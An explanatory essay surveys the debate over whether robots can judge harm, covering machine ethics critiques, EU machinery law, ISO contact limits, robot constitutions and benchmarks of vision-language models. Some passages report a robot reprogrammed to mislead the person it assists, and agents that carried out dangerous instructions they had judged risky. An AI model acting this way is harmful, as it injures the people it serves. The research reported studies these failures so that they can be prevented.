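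Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, described the difficulty in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017). The programmer would have to make the robot foresee every consequence of its actions, including people's reactions, and recognise which were harmful. The harms might include psychological trauma, emotional upset and physical damage that appears only years later.

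Even if the duty not to harm belongs to people, designers cannot prevent all harm if nobody can write a program that does so. The laws as they stand would therefore have to be narrowed for designers, from a duty to prevent harm to a duty to take proper care. The British group made this change. Their second rule applies only "as far as is practicable", and their third concerns the processes makers use to design robots. For those processes, the group looked to the technical standards, quality marks and software tests that already govern toys and household appliances.

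In Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the draft recital both insightful and wrong-headed. He agreed that programmers cannot code laws such as Asimov's in their usual wording, and that for now humans bear all the moral and legal burden. But he thought the committee had missed that people can put parts of their moral and legal codes into software, or at least make the software compatible with them. His example was a self-driving car programmed to try to follow traffic rules. He also suggested designing robots so that people could prove that the robots' planning obeys certain principles, as Dennis and colleagues had done for a consequence engine.

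Sandberg acknowledged that this would require designers to give up methods that nobody can verify, such as deep neural networks. That drawback has grown since 2016, because the large AI models that now run some robots are deep neural networks.

His reply is fair but limited, because the easiest parts of the law to put into software are rules, such as speed limits. "Do not let her come to harm" is a standard, and the car example does not help with standards.

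### Whether machines lack something that judgement needs

Sharkey doubted that robots could be moral at all. She drew on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the biology of attachment. Mammals feel pain and anxiety when they or their young are in danger, and pleasure when they are safe and in company. More complex social feelings, such as shame at disapproval, grow out of these. Robots have no living bodies, so they cannot feel pain or care about themselves, let alone others. Sharkey also argued that without guilt or regret, robots could not reflect on what they had done and improve.

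She did not claim to have proved that this will always be so. It seemed to her that whether machines could ever have such feelings was a matter of belief, since there was little evidence that they would. She thought researchers could gain something by continuing to work on ethical robots, but that it was more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

She cited a 2009 observation that robots could not robustly understand ordinary language, but large AI models have since made that part of her case out of date. The argument from biology has not dated, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. A robot does not need to feel pain to predict that a fall on ice will break a hip, just as a doctor can diagnose an illness she has never had. The argument is stronger for harms such as humiliation or loneliness, which people often notice in others because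 they have felt them, though a robot might still learn the signs.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons that rest on claims about moral judgement in general. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer to follow. Philosophers of very different schools accept that applying a moral principle takes sensitivity and imagination. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that no rule of conduct could be free of exceptions. A machine that only follows rules would therefore sometimes go wrong in cases its rules did not fit.

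*Making Moral Machines* answers a similar worry by pointing out that people also struggle to write explicit rules for playing the board game Go expertly, yet AI systems became experts at it (Formosa and Ryan). The paper suggests that a machine might likewise learn morality from examples without anyone having to codify it. The analogy is imperfect because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which shows whether the machine played well. The ethicists who supplied MedEthEx with its verdicts had no comparable result to check them against.

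The other objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They argued that a machine cannot take anything as a reason, so it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons. Many people would feel a similar unease about a carer who did everything correctly but did not care whether her patients lived or died. Purves and colleagues thought the objection was serious but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machine made far fewer mistakes than people do.

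This objection is about whether people should hand certain decisions to machines. It would apply even to a machine that always judged harm correctly, so it doesn't help settle whether machines can judge harm. If a robot warns the woman about the ice in time, she avoids the fall whatever its reasons.

Some machine ethicists accept that responsibility lies with people. Susan and Michael Anderson distinguish doing the morally correct thing from being morally responsible for it, and they think responsibility requires intentions and free will. They consider it an advantage that robots lack these, because they want the blame for a robot's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders.

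### Whether anyone needs moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins of Delft University of Technology asked why anyone should build moral machines, rather than whether engineers can. They judged all the reasons that machine ethicists had given inadequate and called for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

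They disagreed that robots need ethics to avoid harming people. Many machines can harm people, they argued, and engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or restricting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is safety, they wrote, researchers should call the result a safe robot. They also thought the word "harm" could cover too much. If it includes the misuse of personal data, an internet-connected kettle can do harm, and it would need moral reasoning if every machine that can do harm needs it.

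Formosa and Ryan agreed about kettles and toasters but called the choice between safe and moral machines a false one. They described three kinds of case in which safety alone does not settle what a robot should do:

- Doing nothing will allow harm. A safe robot will not push someone into a river, but it will not pull them out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
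- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, as when a patient chooses not to take her medication.

They added an important condition, that a robot needs moral judgement in these cases only if passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A care robot usually has time to telephone someone about a missed pill, but it has no time to call if a small child runs towards a road. In that example, which the Andersons used, the robot might rightly push the child over, hurting him slightly, to keep him away from a speeding car.

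Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also addressed the argument that, because designers cannot predict every situation, they must give the robot its own judgement. They replied that designers can restrict the situations instead. Nobody knows which move the program AlphaGo will make next, but this endangers no one because it only plays Go. The reply works for board games and fenced-off factory robots, but much less well for a home care robot, which is useful partly because it can cope with whatever happens in a home.

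Their argument against the idea that moral machines are inevitable was stronger. They argued that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role, as a therapy dog does in a care home. Their main example was Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, while the human operator still decides what to do.

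*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who disagreed about much of this. Fabio Fossa objected that Corti proves little because it is not autonomous. He argued that if a job calls for moral agency when a person does it, giving the whole job to a machine also gives the machine a moral role. Winfield agreed that machines with explicit ethical reasoning were not inevitable and said he was sceptical about using them in the real world. His interest was in the scientific question of whether anyone could model moral behaviour on a computer. He considered the moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop such machines commercially.

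Adam Poulsen suggested a way to combine the two approaches, using the example of a self-driving wheelchair. Its sensors make it stop before it hits anyone. It can also let an impatient user who values independence take over the controls. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again. The safety feature always overrides the ethical decision, so a mistake about what the user values should not cause a collision.

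Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also had doubts about robots that overrule their owners. They imagined an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it might contribute to poor health, but refusing would override an adult's choice. They thought anyone who wanted robots to decide such things should first be able to say which answer is good. Formosa and Ryan, replying to the general worry about moral disagreement, argued that people have to make hard choices all the time without universal agreement.

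The critique shows that not every robot capable of harm needs moral reasoning, but some may still need it. Those cases are fairly narrow, and in most of them doing nothing is dangerous and there is no time to ask a person.

### An ethical robot turned aggressive

Winfield's doubts about using ethical robots had some experimental support. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that such a robot is easy to turn against the person it is supposed to help.

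The experiment was based on a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots stood in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, where two positions marked on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. A red robot played the human and a blue robot played the assistant. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. It could walk to either button, point to either button, or do nothing, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

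About once a second, the assistant worked out from the human's direction of movement which button she was heading for, and predicted where both of them would end up under each of its five options. It scored each final position by its distance from the incorrect button, using the same formula as in the experiments with the dangerous table. The farther away the position, the higher the score. One line of code then determined which score counted:

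| Version | What the robot maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button if she was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever she was doing |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and otherwise left her alone |

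The aggressive robot's only effect was to make the human lose. It gained nothing from its behaviour and never went to the correct button itself.

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones, because both need predictions of what people will do and information about what they want. They considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They argued that preventing misuse requires legislation, and repeated the British group's view that responsibility must always lie with humans.

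The experiment is not evidence either way on whether robots can judge harm. The aggressive robot had to identify the outcome that was bad for the human as accurately as the ethical one did in order to mislead her. But harm in this arena meant standing near a particular button, and the experimenters told the robot which button that was.

The change was easy partly because the design puts all of the robot's priorities into one short formula, which also makes them easy for an inspector to check. But a law that only forbade the robot to harm people would do nothing about a designer who put a minus sign in that formula. Punishing him would require a law that binds designers.

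## The case that law can set harm limits a robot only has to obey

A law that binds designers still has to specify what they must build. If it requires only that they prevent harm, they have to interpret the same vague word that the robot could not apply. Supporters of a third position think people can settle most of what "harm" means before anyone switches the robot on, and then give the robot numerical limits to obey. A lorry's speed limiter works this way, keeping the lorry below a set speed without any representation of why high speeds can kill.

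Turning a duty into numbers takes four steps:

1. A legislature names an interest it wants to protect, such as people's health.
2. A standards body translates that interest into limits that an instrument can measure, such as a force or a distance.
3. The maker designs the robot to stay within the limits and tests whether it does.
4. The robot's controller enforces the limits while the robot works.

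People have to think about harm in the first three steps. The controller only compares one number with another.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to many robots sold in the European Union from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that worked similarly. It covers machines from circular saws to robot arms, but not weapons, motor vehicles or machines built specially for the military or police. It places duties on companies and people. A manufacturer may sell only machines that meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in an annex, and takes responsibility for their compliance by drawing up a declaration of conformity.

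The annex defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". This is much narrower than harm in Asimov's sense, which can include an unwanted locked door even though it injures nobody. The maker also has to deal only with hazards the machine may generate. The maker of a care robot must keep it from crushing the woman's hand, but this law does not require the maker to have it stop her from climbing an icy hill. Like the British group in 2010, the lawmakers left out Asimov's duty to prevent harm from other sources.

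Most of the requirements are still legal standards. Makers must design moving parts to "prevent risks of contact which could lead to accidents", or fit guards or protective devices. That requirement is of little use to an engineer choosing a motor, because it does not specify how hard a moving arm may touch someone.

The numerical limit comes from a technical standard. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) describes *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), its standard for industrial robot installations, as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the law. If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard,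 the Commission may write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect.

Makers assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament and Council require an outside assessor for a few categories, including machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. This gives makers a reason to keep learned behaviour separate from safety functions. An AI model could decide that the robot should pass someone a cup, while a simple controller with fixed settings limits the arm's speed and force. In Poulsen's self-driving wheelchair, the collision sensors likewise always override the wheelchair's ethical choices.

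The Regulation also requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space. Makers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must collect evidence of any interference. These duties address Vanderelst and Winfield's worry about hackers, at least where the altered code could injure someone.

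### Risk assessment by severity and probability

A maker has to work out what could go wrong before choosing any limits. The European Parliament and Council define risk as a combination of an injury's probability and severity, and prescribe the order of work. Suppose a company makes a robot arm that hands plates to people in a kitchen.

The company first sets out what the arm is for and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a child hanging from it. It then lists the hazards. The arm might hit someone's face, or the gripper might close on a finger. For each hazard, the company estimates the severity and probability of injury and decides whether the risk needs reducing.

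If a robot poses a risk that must be reduced, the company making it has to try the remedies in a fixed order. It must first remove the hazard by design where it can, for example by using a motor too weak to break a finger. Next it must add protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the arm. It may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

Severity depends partly on whether people recover. Jan Zimmermann, who works on robot safety for Germany's statutory accident insurers, separates minor injuries that usually heal, such as bruises, from serious ones that usually do not, such as amputations (*Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, 2024). When the Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter checks, it must also consider how many people a hazard could affect and how often they are exposed to it.

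This still requires judgement. If the kitchen arm will bruise someone about once a month and crush a finger about once in a thousand years, the company has to decide how many bruises are as bad as a lost finger before it can say which risk is greater. The Regulation gives no formula for comparing injuries and no figure for an acceptable risk. Winfield's robot scored danger as it moved, whereas here an engineer scores it at a desk, with time to think and colleagues who can object, but without knowing who will be in the kitchen.

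Limits have a large advantage over a list of approved actions because they can work in situations the designer did not foresee, which partly answers Wallach and Allen's worry about such situations. A designer who caps the force of an arm has to foresee that the arm might hit someone, but not why. The cap works equally well whether the cause is a software bug, a badly worded order or interference from an animal.

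### How the contact limits were made

For decades most factory robots worked behind fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a space with workers and may bump into them, so somebody had to set *contact limits*, the greatest force or pressure a robot may exert on each part of the body.

Much of the work came from the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body for the country's accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the institute first searched the literature for data on injuries from blows and squeezing. It used the data to draw up initial limits for every area of a simple model of the body, then included those limits in a recommendation on workplaces with cobots.

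The institute then worked with the medical faculty of the University of Mainz from 2011 to 2014 to map human pain thresholds. The researchers slowly pressed a small plunger against about 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body to find the point at which pressure became painful.

The results went into ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for cobots with an annex of contact limits (ISO, 2016). ISO warned that it expected the values "to evolve in future editions". In February 2025 it added the content to a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot installations, which is now more than 250 pages long.

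The 2025 standard separates two kinds of contact, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In *transient* contact, the robot only pushes the body part, which can move aside. The standard also sets separate limits for force and pressure. Force usually matters more when a broad, padded surface hits someone, and pressure when the surface is sharp. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag, may be harmless from a flat palm but would be dangerous from the tip of a screwdriver.

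The slow plunger was better suited to clamping than to sudden blows. The early limits for blows relied on the literature and on what DGUV calls "estimated factors". DGUV's institute and the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation later measured force and pressure limits for blunt and semi-sharp impacts. They sent the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

### What the 75th percentile means

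In his slides, Zimmermann describes the load limit as "based on 75th percentile of pain threshold". If the percentile is counted in the usual way, from the lowest value up, the limit protects only one person in four from pain, not three in four as a reader might easily assume.

If 100 volunteers stand in order of the pressure at which each begins to feel pain, with the most sensitive first, the 75th percentile is roughly the seventy-fifth person's threshold. At that pressure, about 75 people feel some pain and about 25 do not. To spare 75 of them, the limit would have to be at the 25th percentile, and to spare nearly everyone it would have to be lower.

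Setting the limit at the pain threshold is defensible. The threshold is the point at which pressure starts to hurt, which for most healthy people is well short of injury. Any contact with a cobot should also be accidental and only occasional. Stricter limits would make robots slower and weaker, and some would no longer be worth using, so workers might go back to lifting heavy parts themselves. DGUV says it aims to keep the strain "low and tolerable".

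But "tolerable" is a value judgement, and setting the number required several. Someone chose pain as the usual criterion rather than the onset of swelling or a small bruise, decided that it was acceptable for most people to feel that pain, and chose whose bodies to measure. The Mainz team could measure the pain threshold of a forearm, but no experiment could tell them how many people a robot may hurt. Researchers at an insurers' institute and experts on ISO's robotics committee chose that percentile without a vote by the legislature.

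The limits fit some people badly. A woman in her eighties may bruise at a pressure that leaves a factory worker unmarked. A painless push could also knock her over, and the fall would do far more damage than the contact, but a contact limit covers only injuries where the robot touches her.

### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller cannot determine in advance how much force a collision will produce, but it can control the arm's speed, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They model the body part as a mass with a spring in front of it that represents soft tissue. On impact, the spring has to absorb the arm's kinetic energy relative to the person.

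That energy is ½μ*v*², where *v* is the speed of the arm relative to the person and μ is the effective mass of the two together. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with a force *F* has absorbed *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

The effective mass, μ, is given by 1/μ = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ, where *m*ᵣ is the mass of the robot and *m*ₕ is the mass of the body part. It is always smaller than either mass, because a light object that is free to move gets pushed aside before it absorbs the full impact.

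The table shows this calculation for an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg. The inputs are illustrative but similar in size to those engineers use for cobots. The force limit is 280 newtons for a brief blow and 140 newtons for clamping.

| | Hand, free to move | Chest | Hand trapped against a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit | 280 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
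| Mass of body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg | cannot move |
| Effective mass | 0.57 kg | 8 kg | 10 kg |
| Highest speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

A robot arm has to move less than half as fast near a person's chest as near their hand, even though the chest is three times softer. This is because the hand is light and is knocked aside, while the trunk stays in place and absorbs the blow. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away, and the permitted speed falls to about an eighth of that for a free hand. The real figure would be even lower if the motor kept pushing after the impact.

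An engineer can do these calculations before the robot arrives. If someone has worked out which parts of the body the arm could reach and set its speed for the worst case, the arm does not need to recognise a chest. The engineer can then check the result by driving the arm into an instrument that gives way as a human body would, such as the one DGUV's institute has built.

### From a speed to a distance

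Some robots are too heavy or too fast for any contact to be safe. The alternative is to stop them before anyone reaches them, which the standards call speed and separation monitoring. The robot measures the distance to the nearest person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum.

To find the minimum distance, engineers add how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels before its brakes act, and how far it travels while braking. They then add an allowance for an outstretched arm and for sensor errors. The table assumes that the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk pace, and that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react. Braking takes 0.3 seconds from full speed and half as long from half speed.

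| | Robot moving at 1 m/s | Robot moving at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot travels before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowance for reach and sensor error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

The person's walking makes up more than half of both totals, so the assumed walking speed is important, and that assumption suits a factory better than a home. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres while the faster robot reacted and stopped, so the minimum distance would have to rise to 1.65 metres. A robot keeping that distance would hardly ever be allowed to move in a small kitchen.

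A limit protects nobody if the part that enforces it fails, so the 2025 standard also lists the safety functions a robot installation may need and how reliable each should be. According to IBF Solutions, one mandatory function holds the robot to a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from the recommended reliability, but only after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard have lighter requirements.

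### Safety intelligence instead of morality

Contact limits and distances were designed for robots that do a known job in a known place. In *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun considered how far the same approach could go with robots that act more freely among people. They doubted that Asimov's laws could ever be a suitable basis for an artificial moral agent that keeps people safe.

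Weng and his colleagues were concerned about *open-texture risk*, the danger from a robot's unpredictable interactions with people in places that haven't been arranged for it. They proposed *safety intelligence*, a set of restrictions on the robot's AI meant solely to keep its autonomous behaviour within safe bounds. The robot would not work out what is right. They also discussed a *legal machine language*, in which lawyers and engineers would write legal requirements as code that a robot could process directly.

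This approach resembles Arkin's ethical governor for military robots. The main difference is that lawmakers would set the constraints in public and apply the same ones to every robot of a given type, so citizens would not depend on the moral views of whichever company made the robot. An inspector could also read the constraints, which no one can do with the moral standards a neural network has learned.

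It is less clear how much of the law could be translated into code. "Within a metre of a person, move no faster than 250 millimetres per second" is easy to code. "Do not lift a patient who does not want to be lifted" is not, because the robot would have to recognise a refusal. MedEthEx had the same difficulty and relied on a human to resolve it. The lawyers could replace the second rule with something measurable, such as a button that the patient must press before each lift. That would work for many patients, but not for one who presses the button because she is confused. Safety intelligence therefore works best for dangers that sensors can measure. In 2009 it was a proposed legal framework, and there was no robot to test it on.

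### Committees that nobody elected

The approach moves the judgement about harm from the robot to a committee, and critics object that nobody elected the committee. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which may send experts to any committee that interests them. Those experts are often engineers from companies that build or use the machines. For cobots, the European legislature required makers to prevent accidents, but an ISO committee decided how much a robot may hurt a worker.

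People affected by the limits may also have trouble getting access to them, because standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and sell them. In 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Malamud* that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain harmonised standards. IBF Solutions reports that the copyright question remained unresolved after the ruling, which put the official listing of the new robot standards in doubt. The Commission listed them in September 2026.

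The complaint has official support in the related field of AI standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request by the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the organisations that write those standards. The Commission delegates the writing of machinery standards in the same way.

Defenders can point to several checks. The standards are voluntary, and the Commission assesses each one before listing it and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. In October 2026 it also proposed wider participation by smaller firms and clearer use of those specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

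In practice, the harmonised standards are less voluntary than they seem. Under the Machinery Regulation, makers of some dangerous machines may certify their own products if they follow the standards in full; otherwise, they must pay for an outside assessment. Even where that rule doesn't apply, a company that ignores the standards has to prove safety in some other way, and few would choose to.

A better reply is that parliaments lack the knowledge to set force limits. They could not sensibly debate how many newtons a forearm can take, and they would struggle to keep the figures up to date. But a legislature needs no training in biomechanics to decide whether a robot may cause brief pain to three-quarters of the people it hits or to one in twenty. It could set that percentile and leave the committee to measure the corresponding force. The Machinery Regulation does not do this, though the method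 would allow it.

### Robots that can fall over

The other main criticism is that the limits suit factory robots and not the humanoids that companies now want to sell. ISO stated that its 2016 specification "does not apply to non-industrial robots", although it thought the principles might be useful elsewhere. The scope of the 2025 standard, as published by CEN, lists matters that need more than the standard provides, including mobile platforms, places open to the public, and special conditions such as molten metal and ionising radiation.

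The main difficulty is stopping a two-legged robot safely. Almost every safeguard for a robot arm ends with cutting the power, because an arm bolted to the floor is safe once it is still. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance to stay upright, so cutting its power may drop it on the person the safeguard was supposed to protect. The European Parliament and Council require an emergency stop to halt the hazard "without creating additional risks", which would be hard for many humanoids to meet by switching off.

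With the illustrative figures above, the force limit for the chest allows a blow of about 1.6 joules. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor releases about 470 joules when it falls, some 300 times as much. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but slowing the robot's arms would not bring the fall within the contact limits.

Humanoids would also work among people the limits were not written for. A household cannot train everyone near the robot or keep children out of the building, as an employer can, and a frail resident may be unable to step back when the robot stumbles.

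Supporters of limits can answer that these gaps are in the current numbers, not in the method. The Machinery Regulation already requires machines of any shape to be stable enough not to fall over, and it requires makers to take account of the psychological stress of working beside them. These requirements still have to be turned into measurable limits for humanoids. Engineers could measure how far a given humanoid reaches when it falls and keep people outside that distance. They could also require it to crouch or sit before losing power, and test how often it succeeds. This answer is reasonable for a warehouse but weaker for a care robot, which has to be close to a person to help them out of a chair.

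In 2025 an ISO group began work on such a standard, ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. Its title is limited to industrial robots, so it would not settle what a humanoid may do in a home. The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies for standards on autonomous mobile machinery, with the first due in January 2026 and follow-up work running to 2034.

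The EU's official lists of machinery standards have not kept up with robots. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new industrial robot standards to the list under the old directive in September 2026, along with standards for dozens of other machines, but none for humanoids. The decision also repeals that list on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes over. In April 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its first list under the Regulation. Unless it lists the robot standards there by 20 January, even the maker of an ordinary factory arm will lose the presumption that following the standards satisfies the law.

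## The case that robots can learn what counts as harm

A contact limit deals only with dangers that an engineer has thought of and an instrument can measure. Nobody has written a limit for putting a tissue box on a lit burner, and a robot arm could do it slowly and gently enough to stay within contact limits. People know it is a bad idea because they know what tissue boxes and burners are. Some researchers think robots can learn this from text and pictures people have produced, without anyone first defining harm for them.

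In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English, and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this objection and argue that it is out of date because AI models can now apply rules written in English.

Two kinds of model control such robots. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a general AI model, such as GPT-6 or Claude, trained on huge amounts of text and images. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a VLM that engineers have further trained to output movements, mostly by having it imitate demonstrations.

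### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a tissue box on the stove while the burner is lit. A robot with all the safeguards that researchers now propose would go through four steps:

1. The camera takes a picture, and software passes it to the model with the instruction and perhaps a description of the robot's job. Nobody has to tell the model that there is a burner in the picture or that it is lit.
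2. The model proposes an action. A VLA outputs arm commands directly. A VLM usually picks from a few commands that programmers have written, such as "grasp whatever is at this point in the image".
3. A model receives the picture, the proposed action and a *robot constitution*, which is a list of rules in ordinary language. It answers whether the action would violate the constitution.
4. A separate controller keeps the arm's speed and force within fixed limits, whatever the model has decided.

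Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example of the constitution check in which a robot chef, working under a constitution of 384 rules, is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The Gemini model doing the check flags the instruction as breaking the rule about addressing hazards, especially fire, and suggests turning off the stove first.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, because the company considers no single layer a perfect barrier. The controller would not flag the tissue box, and the constitution check might react too slowly to a child running under the arm.

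### Writing a constitution from examples

Asimov started with three general laws and wrote stories about the cases they got wrong, while Sermanet and colleagues started with the cases. They took photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had a Gemini model suggest a way to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator altered the picture, and Gemini then wrote several possible jobs for a robot in that scene, good and bad instructions for each job, and rules that would exclude the bad instructions.

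The answer to a question can depend on the robot's job. Cutting the leg off a table with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler that is supposed to be clearing away dinner. Other questions came from hospital injury reports, including one about a 68-year-old woman about to climb on a chair to reach a high shelf.

This process also produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. It contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and people voted to settle the preferred answer.

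With the best generated constitution, models agreed with the human answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with any written by people. An automatic process that added nuance to the rules raised agreement under one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even with the best constitution, models disagreed with the human answers about one time in six, though Sermanet and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before.

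They also found that a short constitution depends on the model already being well-intentioned, while a long, prescriptive one holds up better if someone has tampered with the model. AI companies now write such documents for their general models too. Under the constitution that Askell and Carlsmith drafted for Anthropic, Claude models should avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful".

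A robot constitution is easy to read and amend, so a legislature could in principle write part of one. But its instructions, such as "Address potential hazards", are standards rather than rules like a speed limit, so the model still has to judge what counts as a hazard.

### Naming a hazard in a picture

Current models are good at recognizing when an instruction would cause harm. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. They showed the scenes to twelve vision-language models and asked whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk. Ten of the twelve answered yes for more than 87% of the instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored highest, at 98.9%.

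Nobody had given the models a list of these hazards, whereas the designers of the 2010s robots had to enter every one. The test itself was based on a list drawn from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys. It included only 17 of 57 candidate types, partly because the simulator could not show hazards such as gas leaks or chemical burns. The scores therefore cover familiar household dangers that are visible in a picture.

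They also leave out false alarms. Chang and colleagues asked the yes-or-no question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that labeled every scene risky would have scored 100%. False alarms matter because most instructions in a home are harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 instructions are dangerous, and that a check catches nine of them but also stops 5% of the harmless ones. It would stop the robot about 59 times, about 50 of them by mistake, and many owners would turn the check off.

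A robot also has to notice danger while things are moving. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs could detect unsafe actions by household robots as they happened, and proposed a monitor that runs alongside the robot. The design had to balance accuracy against delay, because a warning is useless if it comes too late to prevent an accident. The second version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, covers everyday physical knowledge, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand a child hot coffee.

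### Choosing a safe action

Chang and colleagues then gave the same models control of a simulated robot arm, with the same scenes and instructions. The models could refuse at any point. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so refusing was the only right answer.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
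| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Across all twelve models, the arm caused harm in 37.4% of runs and the model refused in 27.3%. In the rest, the model attempted the task but failed. Qwen's harm rate was very low because it failed at nearly everything it tried.

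The models caused harm in 49.7% of runs when the instruction sounded harmless and only the picture showed the danger, as with "turn on the stove". The rate was 25.2% when the instruction itself made the danger clear, as with putting a knife on a baby. Poisoning was the hardest category. The models caused harm in 61.1% of runs that asked them to put a closed medicine bottle within reach of a baby or next to food.

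To find out why, Chang and colleagues had another model sort the harmful runs by the short thoughts each agent wrote as it worked. In 48.7% of these runs, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead anyway, usually while trying to be careful. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against the wrong danger. These thoughts are imperfect evidence, since the agents wrote them after choosing their actions and may have noticed more than they mentioned. But reminding the agents that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%, which suggests that many had the knowledge and weren't using it.

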